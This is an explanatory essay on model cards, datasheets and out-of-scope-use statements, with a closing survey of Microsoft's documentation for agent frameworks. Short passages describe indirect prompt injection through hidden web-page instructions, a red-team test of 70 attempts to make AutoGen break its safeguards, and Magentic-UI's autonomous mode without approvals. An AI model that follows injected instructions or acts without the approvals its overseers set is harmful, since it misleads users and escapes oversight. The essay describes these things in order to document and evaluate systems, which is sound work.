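# Model cards and datasheets for AI research releases: intended use, out-of-scope use and known biases in agent frameworks

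## What are model cards and datasheets, and what does each record?

Model cards and datasheets are short documents that researchers and companies publish with AI models and datasets. A model card accompanies a trained model and records what its makers built it for, how they tested it and where it performs badly. A datasheet accompanies a dataset and contains answers to a list of questions about why and how its makers collected the data and which tasks it suits. Both formats date from 2018. They usually accompany research artefacts, meaning models, code or datasets released alongside research, though companies have since adapted them for commercial products.

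Machine learning developers usually build on a model that someone else trained or a dataset that someone else collected, perhaps years earlier and for a different purpose. In 2018, these models and datasets came with little information. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Datasheets for Datasets* that the field had no standard way to document a dataset, even though a model is unlikely to work well in a setting that differs from its training data. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) made the same complaint about trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, because developers had no way to learn a model's systematic errors before using it.

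The standard example comes from face recognition. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial systems failed to detect her face, and then measured the problem with other researchers. A draft of *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) reports that three products already on the market classified lighter-skinned men by gender with nearly perfect accuracy, but had error rates as high as 33% for darker-skinned women.

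Gebru and her co-authors took their proposed remedy from electronics, where every component, however simple, ships with a datasheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The 2020 draft explains that engineers need datasheets because real capacitors depart in different ways from the idealised equation they all follow on paper, and a departure that is harmless in one circuit can ruin another. Similarly, an unnoticed skew in a dataset can spread through everything built on it. International standards specify how manufacturers must test components, which makes the figures in their datasheets comparable. Mitchell and colleagues could find no standard stress tests for machine-learning systems, so the two proposals borrowed the form of the component datasheet without its testing regime.

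### The nine sections of a model card

Mitchell and colleagues at Google posted their proposal for model cards in 2018 and published it in January 2019. They proposed a record of one or two pages with nine sections, and filled in two samples, one of them for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The table gives the purpose of each section and the smile detector's entry for it.

| Section | Purpose | Entry for the smile detector |
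|---|---|---|
| Model details | Identify the model, its version, its makers and its licence | A neural network from Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended use | Name the tasks and users the makers had in mind, and the uses out of scope | Cartoon effects, help for blind people, finding smiling photos; not for detecting emotion |
| Factors | List what could make performance vary, and which of those things the makers tested | Age, gender, race, skin type, camera and lighting could matter; the makers tested age and gender |
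| Metrics | Explain which measures of error the makers chose, and why | Four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | Name the test data and the reason for choosing it | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | Describe the training data, or at least its make-up if the data is secret | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Give the results for each group and combination of groups | Error rates by age, by gender and by both together |
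| Ethical considerations | Record sensitive data, foreseeable harms and steps taken against them | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Add whatever the other sections missed | No results for race or skin type; only two gender categories |

The out-of-scope entry is in the second section. Mitchell and colleagues modelled it on the warning labels of food and toys, and asked makers to name uses that people might easily mistake for the intended one. Their examples are modest and technical, such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). The smile detector's entry goes a little further and rules out using the model to detect emotion. The people who labelled the training photographs judged the shape of the mouth and not the feeling behind it, so a company that used the model to gauge customers' moods would be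 relying on labels that did not record mood.

The third section has two prompts because the factors that matter often differ from the factors that makers can test. The clearest example is skin type, a factor on which Buolamwini had found commercial systems failing. The smile detector's card has no results for it because CelebA has no skin type labels. The card's last section mentions this gap. CelebA does have age and gender labels, but they came from strangers judging by appearance.

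### What an average hides

The technical core of the proposal is disaggregated evaluation: makers report test results separately for each group or condition instead of as one average. For a model that answers yes or no, Mitchell and colleagues recommend four error rates. Write TP and TN for the correct "smiling" and "not smiling" labels, and FP and FN for the wrong ones:

- The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling.
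- The false negative rate, FN / (FN + TP), is the share of smiling faces that it misses.
- The false discovery rate, FP / (FP + TP), is the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong.
- The false omission rate, FN / (FN + TN), is the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong.

Different people care about different error rates. A surveillance operator wants few misses (false negatives), while the people under surveillance want few false alarms (false positives). Some formal definitions of fairness require particular error rates to be equal across groups. Equality of opportunity requires equal false negative rates, and equality of odds requires equal false positive rates as well.

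An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose a detector labels 1,000 faces as smiling. Of these, 900 belong to women and younger men, and 45 of those labels are wrong. The other 100 belong to older men, and 30 are wrong. The overall false discovery rate is 7.5%, but it is 30% for older men and 5% for everyone else.

The real smile detector had a flaw of this kind. Its false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, so many of the older men it labelled as smiling were not. It also had a higher false negative rate for men as a whole, so it missed more of their smiles. Readers need all four error rates to interpret the result for older men, because a group's false discovery rate rises when few of its members smile in the photographs, even if its false positive and false negative rates match everyone else's. Mitchell and colleagues concluded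 that the model might not suit a diverse audience, and that further training on pictures of older men might help.

The finding concerns older men, and results broken down by age or gender alone would have obscured it. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" supports such intersectional analysis with a lawsuit that Emma DeGraffenreid and others lost against General Motors in 1976. The court found no discrimination because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, which left no place for Black women.

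The other sample card covers a model that scores how toxic an online comment is. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but by version 5 the developers had largely fixed this. A card that was never updated would have misled readers about one of the two versions. The format also can't guarantee honesty. Its inventors accepted that a card is only as accurate as its makers are willing to make it, and they wanted outside audits as well.

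### The seven groups of questions in a datasheet

Gebru and colleagues circulated their first draft of the datasheet in March 2018, some months before the model card, and reworked the questions over about two years. The final version appeared in 2021. The questions follow the stages of a dataset's life. Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read most of them before collecting any data, while plans can still change, and they oppose automating the answers because the questions are partly meant to make creators reflect.

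The 2020 draft of "Datasheets for Datasets" includes a worked example for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 news photographs that researchers at the University of Massachusetts released in 2007. The first group of questions, on motivation, covers who made the dataset, who paid for it and what task it was for, which here was deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The next group, on composition, covers what each item is, how many there are, what larger population they represent, and whether the data contains errors or anything that identifies people. According to the answers for this dataset, about 77.5% of the people in it are men, 83.5% are white, and fewer than 2% are aged 20 or under. The dataset's creators had not supplied these figures; other researchers measured them years later.

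Questions on the collection process cover sampling, workers' pay, ethical review and consent. In this case, software had gathered the pictures from news sites, and nobody had asked the people in them for consent. A fourth group of questions covers preprocessing, cleaning and labelling, because these can rule out later tasks without anyone noticing. Text reduced to word counts, for instance, is useless for tasks that depend on word order.

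The fifth group of questions, on uses, was added late, as a result of trials with product teams at two large technology companies. It covers what people have already done with the dataset, what else it could be used for, and whether anything in its composition could lead to unfair treatment. It also includes the question "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" For Labeled Faces in the Wild, Gebru and colleagues answered that nobody should use it for high-stakes tasks such as law enforcement. They gave no reason, and just above they had written that the risk of harm was minimal because the photographs were already public. The reason is clear only from the earlier figures on the dataset's composition.

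The sixth group, distribution, covers licences, fees and export controls. The seventh, maintenance, covers who hosts the data, how users will hear about corrections and whether old versions will stay available. Gebru and colleagues also tried a separate section on legal and ethical questions, but dropped it after finding that product teams answered these questions more readily when they came up at the relevant stage.

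Shorter documentation formats followed. In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) describe a summary format they developed with 12 teams at Google. When they gathered 30 of the company's experts to discuss documentation, the participants readily named bad examples but could not name an exemplary one.

### The Hugging Face template

Most people who see a model card today see it on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 1.7 million models hosted there by mid-2025. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the site displays a model's README file as its card, and machine-readable data at the top of the file lets visitors filter their searches. Margaret Mitchell, the first author of the 2018 model card proposal, helped write Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook*, which introduced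 an updated template in 2022.

Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* splits the old section on intended use into three fields. Direct use means using the model without further training or building it into anything else. Downstream use, an optional field, covers a model that has been fine-tuned for a task or built into a larger application. Out-of-scope use covers foreseeable misuse and what users "ought not do with the model".

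The out-of-scope use field covers uses for which the model will not work, like the 2018 examples, and uses that may work well but that the makers object to. The reasons for excluding a use therefore vary a good deal from card to card. The licence is a separate matter, and under the instructions makers should link to it instead of repeating its terms.

A further section distinguishes bias, risk and limitation. The template defines bias as a stereotype or a difference in performance that disadvantages part of the population, and a limitation as a likely technical failure. Hugging Face also recommends that someone trained to think about technology and society, such as a lawyer or an ethicist, write the parts on bias and risk and help with out-of-scope use, while the developer supplies the test results. It still asks for disaggregated evaluation, but acknowledges that model makers mostly use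 the space for overall benchmark scores. All of this is voluntary, and Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* tells users that they can publish a model without a card.

### System cards, transparency notes and agents

A model does very little on its own, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat repeat a common comparison with a car engine, which needs wheels and steering to go anywhere. Two other kinds of document describe the whole system. A system card is a longer report on a deployed AI system, usually including safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic publish one with each major model. A transparency note is Microsoft's name for a card-like document about one of its AI products or pieces of code, and some of these are titled "Transparency FAQ". Microsoft (2026) still had a transparency note for the consumer version of its Copilot assistant in November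 2026, but in February it had replaced the one for Microsoft 365 Copilot with an "application card".

Agent frameworks fit none of these formats neatly. An agent framework is software that lets a language model plan, call tools and act over many steps, often together with other models. Suppose someone asks an agent to find the cheapest train to Lyon on Friday and add it to their calendar. The framework sends the request to a language model, along with a list of available tools. The model outputs a search query, and the framework runs the search and returns the results to the model. The model then outputs a choice of train, and the framework adds it to the calendar. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished.

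The framework considered here is ordinary code. It has no training data to describe and no error rate of its own, since its results depend on which model the user connects and which tools that model can reach. Most of a datasheet's questions don't apply either, because the framework isn't a dataset. The Hugging Face template covers use inside a larger application only in its optional field on downstream use, and that field still describes the model. Yet *Policy Cards* (2025) notes that agents built on the same model can behave differently under different operating constraints.

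In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found no structured way of documenting an agent's components, intended uses and safety features, so they started a public database. Its second edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 widely used agents. Only four of them had a system card about the agent itself and not just the underlying model. The index excludes agent frameworks because it admits only products that work without programming.

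In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) sketch what a card for an agent would need, drawing on ten interviews with practitioners and a survey of 370 executives. Their list includes the tools and other agents it connects to, how far it acts without approval, and evidence that it can reach only the data its task requires. Their card is a prototype, and both work for Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI. One interviewee, who works in healthcare, described the sort of problem the card should help readers identify. An employee with access to patient records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague without that access, who can then read the records through the agent. Even a complete and accurate card for the underlying model would not reveal this problem.

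## What is an out-of-scope-use statement meant to prevent?

The out-of-scope field was originally meant to prevent honest mistakes, such as scoring one-line messages with a model that needs at least 100 tokens of text. Mitchell and colleagues also suggested pointing users to a better-suited model where one exists. In their example, the makers of a classifier for black-and-white images refer users with colour images to their own colour classifier.

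The out-of-scope-use statement was originally meant for well-meaning readers who lack information. Developers have since also used it to address fraudsters and companies that might turn a research prototype into a product.

### Five reasons to exclude a use

The reason for an exclusion matters because it determines what would have to change before the use became acceptable.

| Reason for the exclusion | What it should prevent | What would lift it |
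|---|---|---|
| Known technical failure | Use on a task that the makers know the model does badly | A new version, with test results showing that the fault has gone |
| Untested setting | Reliance on test results from somewhere else | Tests on data from the new setting |
| Stakes too high for the error rate | Serious harm from errors that would be tolerable elsewhere | A lower error rate, or a dependable way to catch and undo errors |
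| Harmful purpose | Deliberate harm with a model that works | No test result; only a change in the use itself, such as consent |
| Release for research only | Reliance on a prototype as if it were a finished product | Product-level testing, and someone who takes on maintenance |

OpenAI wrote an early out-of-scope-use statement for GPT-2, a language model it released in stages during 2019. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page quotes two exclusions from OpenAI's card, one of which concerns a known technical failure. OpenAI wrote that models like GPT-2 "do not distinguish fact from fiction", so "we don't support use-cases that require the generated text to be true". GPT-2 had learned to continue a text with plausible next words, and nothing in that training checked whether the result was true, which is a problem for a news site but not for a novelist.

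The other exclusion covers an untested setting. OpenAI advised against building GPT-2 into systems that interact with people unless the deployers first studied the biases relevant to that use. It tested the two largest versions for gender, racial and religious bias, found no statistically significant difference between them, and recommended similar caution with every size of the model.

Hugging Face's staff added examples of what such a study might look for. They had the smallest version complete "The White man worked as a" and "The Black man worked as a" five times each. The completions for the white man included a plumber and a journalist, and those for the Black man included a police sergeant and a slave. Ten completions are too few to measure a bias, but they show why OpenAI wanted a study done before customers used the model.

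The makers of the toxicity model in the 2018 proposal built it to support human moderators and ruled out fully automated moderation because errors there do more harm. The model makes the same errors either way, but a moderator can correct a wrongly flagged comment in a few seconds, while without a moderator the error silences somebody. Microsoft applies the same reasoning in its *Fara-7B* announcement to a model that operates a web browser. It recommends running the model in a sandbox (an isolated environment), monitoring it, and avoiding sensitive data and high-risk domains.

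VibeVoice is a Microsoft speech model from August 2025 that can generate 90 minutes of conversation between up to four voices. Its model card, which Hugging Face's *VibeVoice* page reproduces in a copy uploaded by a user other than Microsoft, combines several kinds of exclusion. A single list excludes cloning a real person's voice without recorded consent, languages other than English and Chinese, and background music. Microsoft excludes the last two because it trained the model only on English and Chinese, and because the model produces only speech. It also limits the whole release to research, and advises against commercial or real-world use "without further testing and development".

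A developer should respond differently to each of these items. Someone could test VibeVoice in Portuguese and find that it works well enough to remove the reason for excluding that language. It is unclear whether anyone has, because Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) project page lists "English, Chinese and other languages" for its speech generator. Better voice cloning, however, strengthens the case for excluding impersonation by making it more dangerous. When OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 in November 2019, it similarly said that people are more likely to misuse a text generator as its output becomes more reliable and coherent. Recorded consent would bring voice cloning into scope, but developers can't obtain consent by running a benchmark. The research-only condition is the vaguest item, since Microsoft doesn't specify which tests would be enough or who should run them.

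### How a detector can fail without changing

A model can pass its tests and then do badly elsewhere, even if nobody has altered it. Simple arithmetic shows how this happens.

A detector for AI-generated photographs might have 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of AI-generated photographs, and 90% specificity, meaning it clears 90% of genuine ones. Its makers test it on 10,000 photographs, half of them AI-generated. A news agency then runs it on 10,000 incoming photographs, of which only 1% are AI-generated.

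| | Makers' test | News agency |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated photographs | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms (90% of the AI-generated ones) | 4,500 | 90 |
| Genuine photographs | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| False alarms (10% of the genuine ones) | 500 | 990 |
| All alarms | 5,000 | 1,080 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 4,500 / 5,000 = 90% | 90 / 1,080 = 8.3% |

The detector has the same sensitivity and specificity in both places, and it labels 9,000 of the 10,000 photographs correctly each time, so its overall accuracy stays at 90%. The alarms become unreliable because genuine photographs now outnumber AI-generated ones by 99 to 1, so mislabeling a small share of the genuine ones produces many false alarms.

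If π is the share of cases that are positive (here, AI-generated), the general formula is:

$$\text{share of correct alarms} = \frac{\pi \times \text{sensitivity}}{\pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \pi) \times (1 - \text{specificity})}$$

Statisticians call the share of alarms that are correct the positive predictive value, or precision. It equals one minus the false discovery rate on the smile detector's card. When 1% of cases are positive and sensitivity is 90%, most alarms are correct only if the false positive rate is below about 0.9%. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives a similar example in which the false positive rate is 1% and about 48% of the flagged items would be synthetic.

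The detector still has some use at the news agency. Only 10 of the 8,920 photographs it clears are AI-generated, and an editor with time to check all 1,080 alarms would find 90 of the 100 AI-generated photographs. The danger is in rejecting a photograph on an alarm alone, so a precise out-of-scope-use statement would rule out automatic rejection and still allow screening.

The choice between two models can also depend on the share of positive cases. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several. If 1% of the images were AI-generated, about 57% of the single detector's alarms would be correct but only 13% of the ensemble's, because the ensemble's false positive rate is 9.4 times higher. The paper recommends that users set alarm thresholds based on the share of positive cases in their own setting.

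Conferences now face this problem with software that checks submitted papers for invented references. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested language models on this task. More than half of the references in their main test set were fake, but they estimate the share in real submissions at about 2%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best precision of the tools they had not built themselves. Its published error rates imply that about 92% of its flags were correct on the test set, but that only about 16% would be correct if 2% of references were fake. It also missed more than half of the fakes. A flag amounts to a serious accusation against a named author, and Kim and colleagues recommend treating it only as a reason for human review.

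The calculations so far hold only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new setting, and often they don't. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the genuine references in the main test set, which mostly date from 2021 to 2023, and 76% of those in a newer set from 2024 and 2025. Most of the models that Kim and colleagues tested did much worse on papers published after their training data ended, because they tended to flag whatever was unfamiliar.

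No formula can predict this kind of change, so someone has to test the model in the new setting. However, a developer can calculate the effect of a different share of positive cases in advance if the card gives both error rates, not just a single accuracy figure.

### Objections and replies

Some out-of-scope statements can be read as legal disclaimers, meant to protect the maker from blame. The out-of-scope list in Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.6 Model Card* covers deceiving people, breaking the law or Microsoft's terms, and creating harmful or abusive content. It doesn't list anything the image generator does badly. For Fara-7B, Microsoft listed three points: it had not evaluated the model for every purpose, users must obey the law, and the model supports only English. Only the last is informative, because the first two apply to any model.

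But an exclusion that admits a weakness costs the maker something. By ruling out uses that need true text, OpenAI told every news site and help desk that GPT-2 was wrong for them, and a company concerned only with blame could have asked users to obey the law and left it there. A fair test is whether a law-abiding developer would do anything differently after reading the statement. Some protection for makers is reasonable too. Pushkarna and colleagues want documentation to inform people without leaving its creators "vulnerable beyond reason", and makers who expect punishment for every weakness they admit will presumably admit fewer. (Whether an exclusion shifts legal responsibility is a separate matter that depends on contracts and statutes.)

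A published statement can also give the maker a standard to act on. On 5 September 2025, 11 days after releasing VibeVoice, Microsoft removed the speech generator's code from its project page because people had used it in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft didn't specify the uses. The statement hadn't prevented them, and removing the code didn't affect copies that other people had already made.

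Out-of-scope uses are harder to define for general-purpose models, because these models have no fixed scope. Microsoft's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, for a model that handles mathematics, coding and business tasks, gives broad use cases such as "enterprise deployments" and has no out-of-scope section. Its "Acceptable use policy" section contains only a note that the provider has not supplied this information. Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* that no single assessment can cover all the uses of a general language model. For example, a tendency to produce false statements may be a high risk when someone wants political information and a low one in creative writing.

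One proposal is to write a separate short document for each risk, which anyone can reuse across models. Each document states who could be harmed and under what conditions, and includes sample outputs that illustrate the risk. People deploying a model then select the risks that matter for their application.

OpenAI took another approach with GPT-2, excluding tasks by what they require instead of by industry. Developers in any industry, including those OpenAI never thought of, can ask whether their task needs true text. But they have to work out for themselves whether the exclusion covers their task, and often do the testing as well. Such exclusions also become outdated. Companies now sell language models for answering factual questions, so a maker in 2026 couldn't just copy OpenAI's sentence. It would have to state how often the model is wrong, and on which kinds of question.

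No list of excluded uses can be complete. OpenAI acknowledged in 2019 that it "cannot be aware of all threats". Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) avoids this problem by naming the permitted use and placing all others out of scope. The model, which finds and repairs security flaws in software, may be used only for defensive work within one Microsoft product, codenamed MDASH.

This leaves no gaps, but it suits a model that Microsoft supplies for a single product and only to approved customers. It also tells readers less about the excluded uses. Microsoft says attackers could exploit the same skills, which explains the ban on offensive work. But a company that wants to defend its own code with a different scanner can't tell whether the model would work badly there or Microsoft just doesn't offer it for that use.

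For most releases, the statement shouldn't try to list every misuse. Mitchell and colleagues asked only for the mistakes that people are likely to make, and a short list can cover those as long as readers don't assume that unlisted uses are allowed. It helps if makers separate the uses they have ruled out from those they never tested. Participants in the studies by Pushkarna and colleagues wanted a similar distinction for datasets. They valued "known unknowns" as much as known facts, and wanted to know whether missing information was secret or simply unknown.

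Finally, a list of misuses could suggest them to readers who hadn't thought of them. Microsoft's list for VibeVoice, for example, includes ransom and getting past voice authentication. Kim and colleagues considered the same risk for their catalogue of 14 types of false reference, which could in theory help someone invent references that are harder to catch. They published it because the types came from publicly documented incidents and they judged that its value to defenders outweighed the risk.

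That reasoning holds for purposes, since fraudsters don't need Microsoft to tell them that a cloned voice is useful for fraud, but it is weaker for methods. Derczynski and colleagues include sample prompts that have led language models to produce harmful text, because testers need them, and they warn that entering some of these prompts may be illegal in some places. A maker can usually name a harmful purpose without explaining how to carry it out.

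Technical limits are more awkward to disclose, because the information that helps honest developers can also help people evade the model. If a spam filter's card gives a minimum length of 100 tokens, spammers learn to write shorter messages. Leaving the limit out would be worse for most users, because they would keep trusting the filter with short messages while spammers found the gap by trial and error.

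### What makes a statement usable

A usable statement names a specific use, gives the reason for excluding it, and cites the evidence. It then offers an alternative, or a test that would bring the use into scope. For the photograph detector, the makers could write:

> Automatic rejection is out of scope where one in ten or fewer photographs is AI-generated. In our test, half the photographs were AI-generated, and version 1 flagged 90% of those and 10% of the genuine ones. At those rates, if only one in ten photographs were AI-generated, half of the flagged ones would be genuine. In that case, the detector can be used to choose photographs for a human to check. Automatic rejection becomes in scope if a test on your own photographs shows that at least 95% of the flagged ones are AI-generated.

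The 95% figure is a judgement about the stakes, and an agency that can easily restore a rejected photograph might accept less. But a developer can see where the limit comes from and dispute it. OpenAI's condition for GPT-2 comes fairly close to this standard because it includes a use, a reason and a required study, though OpenAI didn't specify what result would count as passing. Microsoft's entry on languages for VibeVoice includes a use and a reason, but it has no test results and doesn't explain how the use could come into scope.

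The evidence also needs a version and a date, particularly for models that a company hosts and can change without notice. Kim and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on their main test set in May 2026 and again in September, and the share of genuine references it wrongly flagged rose from 7.2% to 15.4%.

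## What do the documents of agent frameworks say?

Microsoft makes frameworks for building agents, a hosted service that runs them, finished agents, and models trained to act as agents. It documents each product separately, and the documents are easy to compare because several of the products share code or developers. Microsoft's documentation is weak evidence of how LangChain, CrewAI, OpenAI and Google document their competing frameworks.

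The FAQ for Microsoft's *AutoGen* covers a framework in which several agents solve a task by exchanging messages. Microsoft's *Responsible AI and Semantic Kernel* is a transparency note for a toolkit that connects ordinary code to language models. Microsoft Agent Framework has replaced AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, and its FAQ is called *Responsible AI Transparency FAQs*. Foundry Agent Service, which runs customers' agents on Microsoft's servers, has a *Transparency Note*. Microsoft's *Magentic-UI* is a finished agent that operates a web browser under its user's supervision. There are also model cards for Fara-7B and its successor, Microsoft's *Fara1.5-4B*, which are models that use websites by clicking and typing.

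| Release | Stated purpose | Main exclusions | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Kernel | Chat, search, summaries and writing on limited topics | Open-ended writing; uses that could injure people or affect their rights, credit or jobs | No results; developers should test in real conditions |
| AutoGen | Research | Applications without a detailed evaluation; decisions with no human involved | Six sample applications; 70 attempts to break its safeguards |
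| Agent Framework | Enterprise applications and workflow automation | None listed | Software tests only; developers test accuracy and safety |
| Foundry Agent Service | Any use | Uses that could injure people or affect their rights, credit or jobs | Developers test, with measures that Microsoft suggests |
| Magentic-UI | Research on human oversight | Commercial use without more testing; high-stakes decisions; unsupervised use | One benchmark; simulated attacks |
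| Fara-7B | Shopping, booking and other web tasks | Languages other than English; in another section, commercial and high-stakes use | Four benchmarks; automated safety tests |
| Fara1.5-4B | The same web tasks | High-stakes fields; use outside a sandbox with sensitive data; production without more testing | Three benchmarks; automated safety tests |

Microsoft set the strictest limits for its prototypes, and the loosest for the framework it now recommends to businesses.

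### Magentic-UI and its autonomous mode

In Magentic-UI, the user types a request, the software proposes a plan, and nothing runs until the user has accepted or changed it. The agent can browse, open files and run code, but the user must approve any step that looks risky or irreversible. Users can also list websites that the agent may visit without approval. For any other site, it shows the address, the page title and the reason for the visit, and waits for approval.

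Microsoft intends its prototype Magentic-UI for experts who can judge the output for themselves. It advises against commercial use, on the same terms as for VibeVoice, and against high-risk decisions in law enforcement, law, finance and healthcare. Magentic-UI is also poorly suited to audio and video, to online games that need fast reactions, and to long tasks such as summarising 100 papers.

Yet one of Microsoft's examples of a suitable task is summarising a set of papers in a report. The limit therefore lies somewhere below 100 papers, but Microsoft doesn't say where or why. One possible reason is that a serious mistake becomes more likely as the number of papers grows. If an agent has a 99% chance of summarising each paper without a serious mistake, and mistakes are independent, the chance of a report with no serious mistakes is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, for 10 papers, but 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about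 37%, for 100. The user also has ten times as much to check. A task can go out of scope just by getting longer, so it would help users to know the longest task that Microsoft tested.

Microsoft states repeatedly that a human should always supervise Magentic-UI. But the code includes an autonomous mode that switches off shared planning and approvals. Microsoft left this mode out of the interface and reserves it for evaluation "and nothing else", because it lacks the usual safeguards and hasn't had the same safety testing. The mode exists because otherwise someone would have to sit through every benchmark question and approve each plan.

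Anyone who downloads the code also gets the autonomous mode. The same transparency note ends with the MIT licence, which lets people use the software "without restriction". A company that ran the autonomous mode in its daily business would be ignoring Microsoft's advice without breaking the licence. In the terms used here, unsupervised use is out of scope but not prohibited.

Magentic-UI's benchmark results don't cover its recommended use, because the tests didn't involve the domain experts for whom Microsoft intends it. Microsoft tested it on GAIA, a set of questions that require an assistant to search the web, read files and reason over several steps. In autonomous mode, it did about as well as Magentic-One, an earlier Microsoft agent. It did better when software simulated a helpful user, but a real expert may miss errors or approve plans without reading them.

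Microsoft's statements on security are also hard to reconcile. The main threat is indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Microsoft writes under "Limitations" that nobody has made a systematic effort to protect systems using Magentic-UI from such attacks. But under "Risks and mitigations", it reports that it tested Magentic-UI against injected instructions and fake login pages and found its layers of defence effective.

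Both statements can be true, because the tests were preliminary and the warning covers systems that other people build with Magentic-UI. But Microsoft doesn't give the number of attempts or successes, so readers can't tell how much to rely on the tests. The warning is the safer guide for anyone who plans to change the software.

In May 2026, Microsoft released a successor, MagenticLite, that runs on much smaller models. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* says that users can still see what the agent is doing and take over at any time, and that they must still approve actions at critical points such as payments and logins. The agent still works in an isolated environment. However, MagenticLite plans one step at a time, so there is presumably no complete plan to approve at the start, and more depends on whether the software recognises critical points.

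Microsoft's *MagenticLite* comes with a transparency note and a separate page on tasks the agent handles badly. Separating the two makes sense because the list of failures needs updating with each version, while the reasons for keeping a human involved change slowly.

### From AutoGen to Agent Framework

AutoGen's FAQ has no out-of-scope heading, but Microsoft included limits in its answer on intended use. It described AutoGen as a library for research and told developers not to use it in any application without a detailed evaluation of robustness, safety, harm and bias. It also wanted a human involved in every decision about how to use a model's output, so that, for example, generated text is not posted to social media automatically.

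Companies adopted AutoGen anyway. Microsoft Research (2025) reported in January that enterprises were using it to run business processes, and VentureBeat, in *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*, described it as the backbone of many enterprise projects. This doesn't prove that anyone ignored the FAQ, since enterprises could have done the evaluation first, but "for research purposes" no longer accurately described how people used AutoGen.

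Microsoft has since stopped adding features to AutoGen and directs new users to Agent Framework. It describes Agent Framework as the direct successor to AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, created by the same teams. The Agent Framework FAQ has much the same questions as AutoGen's and also lacks an out-of-scope heading, but its answer on intended use is different. Microsoft now lists business applications, cooperation between several agents, and workflow automation. It has dropped the research-only condition and replaced the rule about a human in every decision with advice to keep human oversight of critical decisions.

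Other parts barely changed. Both FAQs list the same six limitations of language models, among them biased training data and invented content, in almost the same words. Agent Framework's FAQ then lists limitations of the framework itself, including both the need for Python 3.10 or later and the danger of letting agents change outside systems. The danger deserves much more space than the Python requirement, because a developer with the wrong version of Python will find out at once.

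Microsoft says Agent Framework is "a development framework rather than a deployed AI system", so it tests whether the components work and whether the Python and .NET versions behave alike. It leaves testing for accuracy and safety to developers, because these depend on the model and the application.

The same was true of AutoGen, but Microsoft still tested it with particular models and tasks. The company measured how often AutoGen solved problems in six sample applications, including mathematics and supply-chain planning. It also had one agent try 70 times to make AutoGen's default assistant break its safeguards, and only one attempt produced text that Microsoft's content filters would have flagged.

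One success in 70 attempts is a rate of 1.4%, but with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval runs from nearly zero to about 8%, assuming the attempts were independent. The default model was GPT-4, so the result probably depends as much on GPT-4 as on AutoGen, and a developer who connected a model with weaker safeguards couldn't rely on it. Still, it gave developers a baseline that Agent Framework's FAQ lacks, with a named configuration, a method they could repeat and a figure to compare with their own.

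In its note on Semantic Kernel, Microsoft explicitly ruled out open-ended writing on any topic and content for political campaigns. It told developers to avoid uses that could seriously injure someone, such as diagnosing patients, or affect a person's legal status, credit, education, employment or housing. It also called Semantic Kernel unsuitable where up-to-date facts are crucial, unless humans review the output or the developer has verified that searching the organisation's own documents works well enough.

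The note for Foundry Agent Service repeats the warnings about injury and legal status almost word for word. It also refers customers who combine several agents to the FAQ for Agent Framework. That FAQ omits the warnings, so a developer who starts with the framework might never see them.

Perhaps Microsoft is stricter about the hosted service because it has contracts with the customers, whereas anyone can download an open-source framework. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Semantic Kernel is open source too. Microsoft may instead think these exclusions belong in the model's documents. Semantic Kernel's list is headed "use cases for LLM AI", and its warning about outdated facts applies more to a model without a search tool than to the toolkit.

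Agent Framework's FAQ covers data better than AutoGen's. Microsoft explains what each kind of outside service can see. A function the developer wrote receives only the data passed to it, while an outside agent may see the conversation history. Microsoft also warns that data may leave Microsoft's security perimeter when an agent connects to someone else's service. These facts about the framework are useful whichever model a developer picks.

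The best exclusion for Agent Framework is in Microsoft's product overview, not the FAQ. There, Microsoft advises developers to write an ordinary function instead of using an agent if the function could handle the task. This advice is specific and offers an alternative, as Mitchell and colleagues recommended for model cards, and it applies to any model and any industry.

Developers may struggle even to learn whether Agent Framework is finished. The repository page for Microsoft's *AutoGen* describes it as ready for production, with long-term support. Microsoft's Foundry note calls it "constantly evolving" and suggests moving successful features to Foundry for production support. The March 2026 version of the FAQ still mentions a preview period. Microsoft probably wrote these passages at different times, and a date and version number on each would have settled the question.

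### Where the Fara cards put their limits

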